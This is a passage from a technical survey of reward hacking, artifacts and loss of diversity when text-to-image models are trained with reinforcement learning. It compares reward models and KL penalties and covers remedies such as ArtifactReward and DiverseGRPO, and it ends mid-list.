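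In their best-known example, they deliberately trained the model to fool ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by rewarding it when the classifier labelled its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The trained model mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. This shows how the reward's gradient pushes a model toward whatever cue the scoring network relies on, in this case texture.

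*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar problem with ReFL, which raised the ImageReward score quickly but taught the model to produce over-detailed images full of fine noise.

### Four rewards on the same model

These early reports each described a few striking pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, made the first systematic comparison across rewards. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps in four set-ups:

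- HPS, the preference reward HPSv2
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and GDino together

During training they tracked eight scores, most of which played no part in the reward.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | What the images showed |
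|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Object and prompt-match scores | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours |
| GDino | GDino | Preference, aesthetic and visual quality scores | Simple scenes built around the objects |
| ORM | ORM | Preference, aesthetic and visual quality scores | Simple scenes built around the objects |
| HPS and GDino | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern | Still unrealistic and saturated |

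The HPS run was the least stable. Hong and colleagues plotted only its first 1,200 steps because its scores began to collapse soon after. Three broader measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

In all four set-ups, the images contained structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably measures whether an object is physically plausible, so the models could score well despite these artifacts.

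Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, developed the same exploits as diffusion models. It produced saturated colours when trained on a preference reward and plain scenes when a detector provided the reward. These exploits therefore depend on the reward and do not require denoising.

Despite the losses on individual scores, only one of the eight trained models ended below its starting point on the overall grade from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. The original 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.278, and its four trained versions scored between 0.329 and 0.379. Seventy per cent of the grade depends on whether the image fits the prompt, and the small model had plenty of room to improve on that. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS, whose overall grade fell from 0.469 to 0.451. Its grade for aesthetics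 rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its grade for realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475.

### Scoring clean and flawed images

To find out why artifacts remained after training, Hong and colleagues tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean image and one with artifacts for the same prompt, chosen by human judgment. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

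| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

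With this many pairs, random guessing would usually pick the unflawed image 43 to 57 per cent of the time. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so they gave almost no information about artifacts. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA fall below it because they tended to score the flawed image higher. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70 per cent of pairs, so a training run would usually get no signal from them about the flaw. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", GDino gave 0.9 to both images, while HPS and ORM scored the flawed one higher.

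ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues built. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Qwen's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure collects labelled images that Qwen misjudges with the current wording, proposes new wordings based on those mistakes, and keeps the ones that work best. About 200 labelled images were enough. Hong and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test images, so the 80 per cent figure may be somewhat too high.

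They then added ArtifactReward to each set-up and trained again. These are the WISE grades for the larger model, with the grade after adding ArtifactReward on the right of each arrow:

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
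| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

Realism rose in every set-up, and the HPS model went from worse than the original to better. The aesthetic grade fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The benefit was smaller on LLM4LLM, a benchmark with different automatic judges, where the larger model trained on HPS and GDino did not improve. All three benchmarks in the study use AI judges, so human raters might see a smaller gain. ArtifactReward is also a learned score, so a model trained against it for long enough could learn to exploit it too.

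### Preference rewards on diffusion models

Diffusion models show the same pattern under preference rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations on several rewards. With preference rewards, the images often collapsed to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. This description comes from looking at samples, not from a count or a human study.

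The type of colour shift depends on the preference model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, on HPSv2 and, separately, on UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the score kept climbing while the images became severely over-saturated and collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. Training on PickScore makes colours fade. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had 55 per cent as much colour variation after training on PickScore as before.

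These shifts match biases in the scores. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore tends to do the opposite.

However, a visible colour shift may account for little of the rise in reward. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* also recoloured the original model's images to match those of the PickScore-trained model. This recovered only 8 per cent of the gain in PickScore. The trained model also scored higher on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, two preference models that were not used to train it.

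Human ratings are a better check than other preference models, which may share the reward model's blind spots. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) asked people to compare the original Stable Diffusion 3 with a version trained on PickScore. They rated the trained version higher for aesthetics but lower for image quality, a trade-off that an overall preference score can hide.

Newer preference models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *HPSv3* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations on each of four preference rewards, and reports that HPSv3 gave more natural colours, fewer distortions and less reward hacking than ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. But *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) found a bias in HPSv3. When a prompt asked for a black-and-white picture, HPSv3 scored an attractive colour picture above a correct one. The paper trained only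 the sampler's settings, not the image model's weights. For most settings, training on HPSv3 raised the images' win rate when HPSv3 was the judge but lowered it when Google's Gemini was.

Some artifacts are so common that researchers now score them routinely. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to grade each image from 0 to 5 on harsh sharpening, unrequested decoration, and artificial grid patterns.

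### Why a reward model fails away from its training data

Reward models make many mistakes even on ordinary images. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* with a benchmark called TIA2. They generated 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided the label. Only 42 per cent of the images were labelled as matching.

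The table below gives the AUROC of four reward models. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect reward model gets 1.

| Reward model | Varied prompts | Counting ("three deer") | Two objects ("a cat and a dog") |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
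| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

ImageReward and PickScore, which learned from human preferences, did better than the general-purpose CLIP and BLIP-2. But PickScore still misranked about one pair in four, and all four models were weaker at counting than at combining two objects. For one pair of images of "a book and a teddy bear", all four gave the higher score to the image people had rejected.

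Optimization makes such mistakes matter more than you would expect from the averages. If a reward model overrates some images and underrates others, training pushes the image model towards the overrated ones, so the errors don't cancel out. Selecting images by score can have the same effect without any training. Kim and colleagues generated 16, 64 or 256 images for a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When they used BLIP-2 to score the images, the selected ones got worse as the pool grew.

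Training can also exploit a reward model further than selection can, because it changes which images the image model is likely to produce. The images in TIA2 came from a model without reward training. Once reward training pushes an image model's outputs outside the range of the human comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate, and its errors can be much larger.

Suppose how much people like a picture depends on its colour saturation $s$, with a true reward of $R = -(s - 1.4)^2$, and the original model's pictures have $s = 1$. The reward model's dataset contains only pictures with a saturation between 0.6 and 1.2. People always prefer more saturation in this range, so a proxy score that keeps rising with $s$ would fit the comparisons well. Training on that proxy helps at first, as the true reward climbs from −0.16 at $s = 1$ to its peak of 0 at $s = 1.4$. The true reward then falls to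 −0.16 at $s = 1.8$ and −1.21 at $s = 2.5$, while the proxy keeps rising. With some garish pictures in the dataset, the network would have learned that too much saturation lowers the reward.

Liu and colleagues similarly observe in their survey of GRPO for image generation that reward hacking often occurs where the reward model is highly uncertain. An image model can earn inflated scores there because there are no human comparisons to correct them.

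More accurate labels help only with the qualities that the annotators judged. Kim and colleagues used TIA2 to tune a corrected reward, TextNorm, which compares an image's score for the real prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts. When they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on it with DDPO, human raters found that the images matched their prompts much better but were lower in quality. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the annotators had mainly judged how well images matched their prompts.

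### What detectors and text readers leave out

Verifiable rewards avoid some of these problems but have gaps of their own. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) explains that the official rule of GenEval, the object-detector benchmark, requires at least the requested number of objects, so a picture of ten cats can pass for "two cats". The reward that Flow-GRPO uses is stricter. For each requested object, it contributes

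$$1 - \frac{|c - \hat c|}{c}$$

where $c$ is the requested number and $\hat c$ is the number detected. Two cats earn 1, three cats earn 0.5 and five cats earn −0.5.

Flow-GRPO training improved what this reward measures. On prompts that specify how to arrange two objects, the detector found each object once and in the right place in 94.3 per cent of images, up from 15.7 per cent before training. The share of images with extra objects fell from 13 per cent to under 3 per cent. The problem lies in what the detector ignores, including the background, lighting and style.

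Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone often produced the correct objects in simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. They describe this as typically worse than the exploits under preference rewards, and say it can appear very early in training. All of their runs lasted 300 iterations, and the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.20 to 0.98. (The starting score is so low because they switched off guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely.)

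Backgrounds disappear even though the reward doesn't penalize them, probably because objects are easier to detect in front of a plain wall. Suppose half of a model's images have plain backgrounds and half have rich ones, and 90 per cent of the plain images pass the check but only 70 per cent of the rich ones. The average reward is 0.8. Plain images average 0.1 above this and rich images 0.1 below, so GRPO makes plain images more likely, even though a rich image that passes gets the same reward as a plain one. Over hundreds of updates, this small advantage can remove most backgrounds.

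The same effect is even clearer when the reward comes from OCR, software that turns pictures of writing into characters. The reward is highest when those characters match the words in the prompt. *GDRO* (2026) reports that FLUX.1, trained with Flow-GRPO on this reward, enlarged the lettering and turned it to face the viewer, which made it easier to read. The images earned the full reward but lost most of their other detail. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found that the lettering took up more and more of the picture during training until the rest of the scene collapsed. Human raters in *The Image as Its Own Reward* judged that Stable Diffusion 3's images followed the requested text better after OCR training but looked worse.

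OCR rewards check even the lettering only partially. OCR returns a string of characters, so a letter with a missing or extra stroke can still count as correct if the software recognizes it. *TextPecker* (2026) calls this structural blindness and replaces the OCR reward with one that counts malformed characters as well as wrong words. *TextAlign* (2026) asks a vision-language model three questions, about the whole image, the words and the individual letters. It argues that a reward at only one of these levels misses some errors.

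A held-out score can miss the same flaws as the reward. *GDRO* used UnifiedReward, which was not part of the GenEval training, to measure how well images matched their prompts. This score rose as the hacking got worse. GenEval prompts name a few objects and little else, so an image that had lost its background still matched its prompt. The decline showed up only in scores for general image quality.

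## Why do reward-trained models lose diversity?

A perfect reward would stop the exploits, but it would not keep a model's outputs varied. A reward scores one output at a time, so producing similar outputs for the same prompt does not lower the score. Some of the loss of diversity therefore comes from the training objective itself. Biases in the reward model and the small number of samples that training draws for each prompt add to the loss.

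### Maximizing the reward alone

Suppose the reward $R$ measures exactly what people want. A model $\pi$ that produces output $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ earns an average reward of

$$\sum_x \pi(x) R(x) \le \max_x R(x)$$

A model's average reward can't exceed the highest reward of any single output, and it reaches that maximum only if the model never produces an output with a lower reward, however small the difference. If one picture of a cat scores 0.900 and all the others score 0.899, the model with the highest average reward draws the first picture every time.

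Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proved this for continuous images. They used a Lagrange multiplier $m$ to keep the total probability at 1, so the quantity to maximize became

$$\int \pi(x)\,[R(x) - m]\,dx + m$$

If any image had a reward above $m$, increasing its probability would raise this quantity without limit. If every image had a reward below $m$, the best choice would be to give them all zero probability, but the probabilities must add up to 1. So $m$ must equal the highest reward, and only images with that reward can have any probability. When several images tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is optimal.

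Jena and colleagues call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but they proved only that variety disappears at the optimum, and the surviving picture need not be a bad one. Even variety can survive if many pictures tie for the highest reward, as they do with a detector that gives full marks to any picture of two cats. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum, but they still saw severe collapse, even when they trained only small LoRA matrices. After DRaFT training on PickScore, SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, produced images of "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn" with hardly any variation in pose or background.

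Clark and colleagues had blamed flaws in the reward models and tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of the reward network's weights each time it scores an image. The images still collapsed at dropout rates above 95 per cent. Jena and colleagues explain why. The random choice $u$ of which weights to switch off doesn't depend on the image, so the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[R_u(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\bar R(x)\big], \qquad \bar R(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[R_u(x)\big]$$

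The average $\bar R$ is another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image. Dropout can change which image that is, perhaps for the better, but there is still only one. The same is true of averaging the scores of several reward models.

### What a KL penalty changes

As a single sum, the KL-penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[R(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

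Its optimum is the tilted distribution, $\pi^*(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(R(x)/\beta)/Z$, with $Z$ as the normalizing constant. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get $R(x) = \beta\log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives:

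$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second is negative unless $\pi = \pi^*$, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

Suppose a model draws four kinds of picture for the prompt "a fox", and the rewards measure exactly how much people like each kind.

| | Photograph | Oil painting | Pencil sketch | Woodcut | Average reward |
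|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Optimum at β = 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.30 |

At β = 0.1, a sketch's extra 0.1 of reward multiplies its probability by $e^1 \approx 2.7$ relative to a photograph, and a woodcut's extra 0.3 multiplies its probability by $e^3 \approx 20$. Multiplying each kind's starting probability by its factor gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.54 and 2.01, and dividing each by their sum gives the row in the table. Lowering β to 0.03 raises the average reward by only 0.10 more but removes nearly all the variety, although people like all four kinds. Photographs and oil paintings stay at a ratio of 4 to 3 in every row because their rewards are equal, so a rare output never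 becomes as likely as a common one with the same reward.

Training without a penalty passes through similar distributions. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a model's images for one prompt into kinds, with shares $w_k$ and average rewards $\bar r_k$, and describe training by the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing species:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

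A kind of image becomes more common if its reward is above the current average and less common if it is below. If each kind's reward stays fixed, the solution is $w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t}$, which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. Training on the fox prompt until $t = 10$ would produce the β = 0.1 row, and training longer would have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Real networks won't follow this path exactly, because the same network parameters produce every kind of image. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies the expected reward as the source of the pressure to collapse, and describes the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

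### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that diversity loss is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. Their main tool is the ratio of two outputs' probabilities at the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)} + \frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}$$

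If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, makes the higher-reward output $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and changing β does not affect the ratio. Setting the left side to zero gives the β at which the more likely output changes. For the fox, woodcuts overtake photographs at β = 0.3/log 4 ≈ 0.22. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the predicted switch was at β = 0.132, and the observed switch was between 0.15 and 0.10.

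The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by that deviation. For the fox, the deviation under the reference model is 0.09, so a β of 1 initially acts like 0.09, and the penalty weakens further as the rewards become more alike. The best strength also depends on the model. When Jena and colleagues added a penalty to DRaFT, SDXL gave its best images at a strength of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

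*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same tilted distribution. It argues that the model can't collapse because the distribution gives a nonzero probability to every output that the reference model can produce. This is true only if collapse means that some of those outputs become impossible. At β = 0.03, a photograph of the fox would appear about once in 5,500 images.

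Another disagreement is about the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, consider this choice a neglected key to preserving diversity in language models. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty has the optimum

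$$\pi(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda - R(x)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the fox at β = 0.1, woodcuts get 0.68, slightly more than the 0.62 under the usual penalty. At β = 0.03 they get 0.90 instead of 0.997. Forward KL softens the collapse when the penalty is weak, but doesn't prevent it.

The analysis so far describes the optimum, but two experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues show that training can end up somewhere else. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small autoregressive language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already produced more often. The optimum would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, because both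 answers earned the same reward.

In the second, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a reward model. GRPO barely changed the average number of distinct answers, which went from 4.01 to 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25. If the objective had a collapsed optimum, the model stopped far short of it.

Better evidence for the theory comes from changing the target. Their method, MARA, picks the good output $z$ that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other output above a quality threshold the reward

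$$R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The extra reward exactly cancels a rare output's lower starting probability, so the optimum makes all good outputs equally likely. With a threshold of 1.0, each kind of fox picture would have a probability of 25 per cent. In the first experiment, many MARA runs learned to output 1 and 2 about equally often. The method requires the reference probability of a finished output, which is hard to compute for image diffusion models.

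*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) compared ways of steering a diffusion sampler in a toy problem. DAS, which steers samples towards high reward, achieved the highest reward and the lowest diversity of the methods compared. This fits the view that the target itself lacks variety, though a toy problem can't show how much of the diversity loss in real image models is due to that lack of variety.

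### When the reward model favours one style

In the fox example, people liked woodcuts best. If they had liked all four kinds equally and the reward model had overrated woodcuts by 0.3, training would have reduced variety just as much without producing images people liked more.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of diversity preference mode collapse and attributes it to over-optimization of the reward model's biases. In one of its examples, a prompt asked for minimalism, but the image model produced a glossy, over-rendered picture that the reward model rated high and people rated low.

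To measure the problem, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts split equally between four qualities:

- **Faces:** prompts ask for people of different ages, ethnicities and features, and a face-recognition network measures how similar the resulting faces are.
- **Style:** prompts name 27 art styles, and the score estimates how much of the variety in a collection of real paintings the images cover.
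- **Layout:** prompts ask for two to five objects, and the score measures how little the objects' positions overlap between images for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** prompts ask for different lighting and colour, and the score adds up the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

Only the layout score compares images for the same prompt. The others test whether a model still produces different images when the prompts explicitly specify the differences, so a low score on them can also mean that the model ignores part of the prompt.

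Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with several methods, including their own, D²-Align. Lower face similarity means more variety, and higher scores are better in the last three columns.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
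| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety on all four measures, including three quarters of its style coverage. Human judgments were consistent with these measures. Twenty people looked at 80 sets of images and chose the model whose images best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent and the original FLUX 26.7 per cent.

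D²-Align corrects the reward instead of adding a penalty. HPS-v2.1 turns the image and the prompt into vectors and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image, which brought it closer to human judgment. They therefore learn a correction vector $b$ to shift the prompt's vector $e$:

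$$e_\pm = \text{normalize}(e \pm b), \qquad \tilde e = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

The corrected reward compares the image with $\tilde e$. First, $b$ trains for 3,000 steps, with the image model frozen, to raise the corrected reward on that model's own images. Then the image model trains for 20 steps with $b$ frozen.

The comparison with the other methods is uneven because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps and reached higher rewards. The last row of the table is a fairer test because it keeps DanceGRPO's settings and changes only the reward. Variety improved on every measure, but the gain in HPS-v2.1 over the original model shrank from 0.051 to 0.009, so some of the improvement may come from optimizing that score less. Weaker optimization can't be the whole explanation, because style, layout and tone all became more varied than in the original model. The correction may also work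 partly by keeping the trained model close to the original, since the vector $b$ learns to give high scores to the original model's pictures.

### What training fails to sample

Policy gradients can only reinforce images that the model produces. If a good kind of image makes up 1 per cent of a model's outputs, a group of 24 images will contain none 79 per cent of the time ($0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$). In most updates, then, no reward directly raises the probability of that kind, while rewards for other images can lower it.

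Training also favors outputs that are already common. In a simple model with a few possible answers, a policy gradient changes the logit of each answer (its raw score before conversion to a probability) at a rate of $\pi(x)(R(x) - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the current average reward. Suppose a model outputs 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.2 and something invalid otherwise, and that both numbers earn a reward of 1 while invalid outputs earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the logit for 1 rises at a rate of 0.12 and the logit for 2 at only 0.04, although both answers are correct. Together with chance in the early samples, this could explain why the runs of GX-Chen and colleagues collapsed further than their optimum. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes a related problem in language models, where training reinforces the first good solution it finds and stops exploring others, but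 it attributes this to reverse KL.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* points out that in image models trained with Flow-GRPO, the network controls the average result of each denoising step but not the amount of random noise, so it can't learn to explore more widely when all its samples fail. But it can learn to turn many different starting noises into nearly the same picture. The paper measured this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on the GenEval reward, by comparing eight images for each of 200 prompts. The average distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of that drop is harmless, because failed images vary a lot and training removes them. But a version trained without the KL penalty lost more variety, producing almost identical compositions with the same pale background in every image. The reward alone doesn't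 require this uniformity, since all fully correct images earn the same GenEval reward.

*DiffExp* (2025) made sampling more diverse during training by varying the guidance strength and giving phrases in the prompt random extra weight. With both DDPO and AlignProp, the model then needed fewer samples to learn and produced better images. This shows that limited exploration lowers the reward a model reaches, but not that wider exploration makes the finished model more diverse.

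The timing of the loss matters as well. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated images that shared their first denoising steps and then went separate ways. The more steps they shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the change in diversity. Yet Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is weakest in exactly those steps. With its noise schedule, the penalty at noise level $t$ is proportional to

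$$\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's velocity. The same change in velocity costs 81 times less at $t = 0.9$, where the layout forms, than at $t = 0.1$, where only details remain.

A sampling method from Jena and colleagues supports this emphasis on the early steps. It blends the predictions of the original and trained models, starting with only the original and ending with only the trained one. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged its images more diverse and higher in quality than those from DRaFT alone. The trained model can therefore finish an image in the style it learned from the reward without determining the whole composition.

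DiverseGRPO instead acts during training, applying a penalty that doesn't weaken with noise to the first four denoising steps and none to the rest. It also clusters each prompt's images by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of the image's cluster. With 16 images, this factor is 4 for an image alone in its cluster and 1.33 for one in a cluster of nine. When a rare side view of an elephant appeared at training step 720, the bonus helped the model keep producing such views. But a bonus like this can reward images for being odd. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* notes that when diversity is simply added as a second reward, more variety can make up for worse images.

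Liu, Huang and colleagues found that DiverseGRPO's images were 14 to 19 per cent more diverse than Flow-GRPO's on DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, with slightly higher quality scores. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore, DiverseGRPO scored 0.152 for diversity and Flow-GRPO scored 0.128. But they ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty because the penalty slowed its gains in quality. The results don't show whether DiverseGRPO preserves more variety than an ordinary KL penalty would.

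## Does the training method change how fast a model overoptimizes?

Training methods can overoptimize the same reward at very different speeds, but a faster method is not always worse. Suppose two methods produce equally good images at any given reward, and image quality peaks when the training reward reaches 0.32. Method A reaches that reward in 100 updates, while method B needs 1,000. After 500 updates, A's images are getting worse and B's are still improving, but stopping A at 100 updates would solve the problem. Stopping earlier would not help a method whose images are worse than B's at the same reward, so that difference is more serious.

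### Do reward gradients find adversarial images sooner?

According to Hong and colleagues, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* proposed that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than policy gradient methods because they have direct access to the reward's gradient.

The geometry makes this plausible. A 512 by 512 colour image contains 786,432 values. For a small change of a given size, moving along the gradient raises the score most. Moving in a random direction typically changes the score about 890 times less, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. Policy gradients learn from random variation between samples, so a faint pattern that fools the reward model is much harder to find this way. However, a denoiser can't adjust every pixel independently, and a policy gradient with enough samples also finds the direction that raises the reward,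 but more slowly.

Some experiments fit the hypothesis. *FewStepRL* (2026) compared training methods for diffusion models that generate in only a few steps. Two of them, ReFL and FewStepOPSD, use the reward's gradient, and both reached their best held-out scores by iteration 100. Those scores then fell while the training reward kept rising. ReFL took 219 seconds per iteration, so its scores peaked within about six hours.

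But policy gradients can fail quickly too. The FLUX run that collapsed on HPSv2 at around step 160 used ordinary GRPO, and *Pref-GRPO* found that reward hacking began later when the reward was UnifiedReward. Missing backgrounds and oversized lettering also appeared in GRPO runs that used no reward gradient.

Methods that use the reward's gradient also differ widely. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several of them. AlignProp raised the training reward only from 23.57 to 24.93, and PickScore, which was not used in training, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. ReFL raised the training reward to 34.95 and PickScore to 21.96. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps, up to the whole trajectory, so exploding gradients may explain its poor result.

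### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim suspected that reward models are least reliable where their scores are steep, meaning that a tiny change to the image would lower the score a lot. They measured this sharpness as

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tilde R(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \kappa} \tilde R(x + \epsilon)\Big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a change to the image and $\kappa$ is the largest size allowed. To estimate the minimum, they took one step of size $\kappa$ against the gradient.

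When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with DRaFT on HPSv2, the sharpness of the reward had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, two held-out scores. Images therefore had lower held-out scores when the reward was sharper. This does not prove that sharpness causes the decline, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated.

A better test is to remove the sharpness and see what happens. Their method, RSA-FT, trains on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood instead of the reward of the image itself. Suppose one image scores 0.36 but drops to 0.28 after a slight change, while another scores 0.34 and drops to 0.33. Ordinary training favours the first, and RSA-FT favours the second. Each update has three stages:

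1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of its score.
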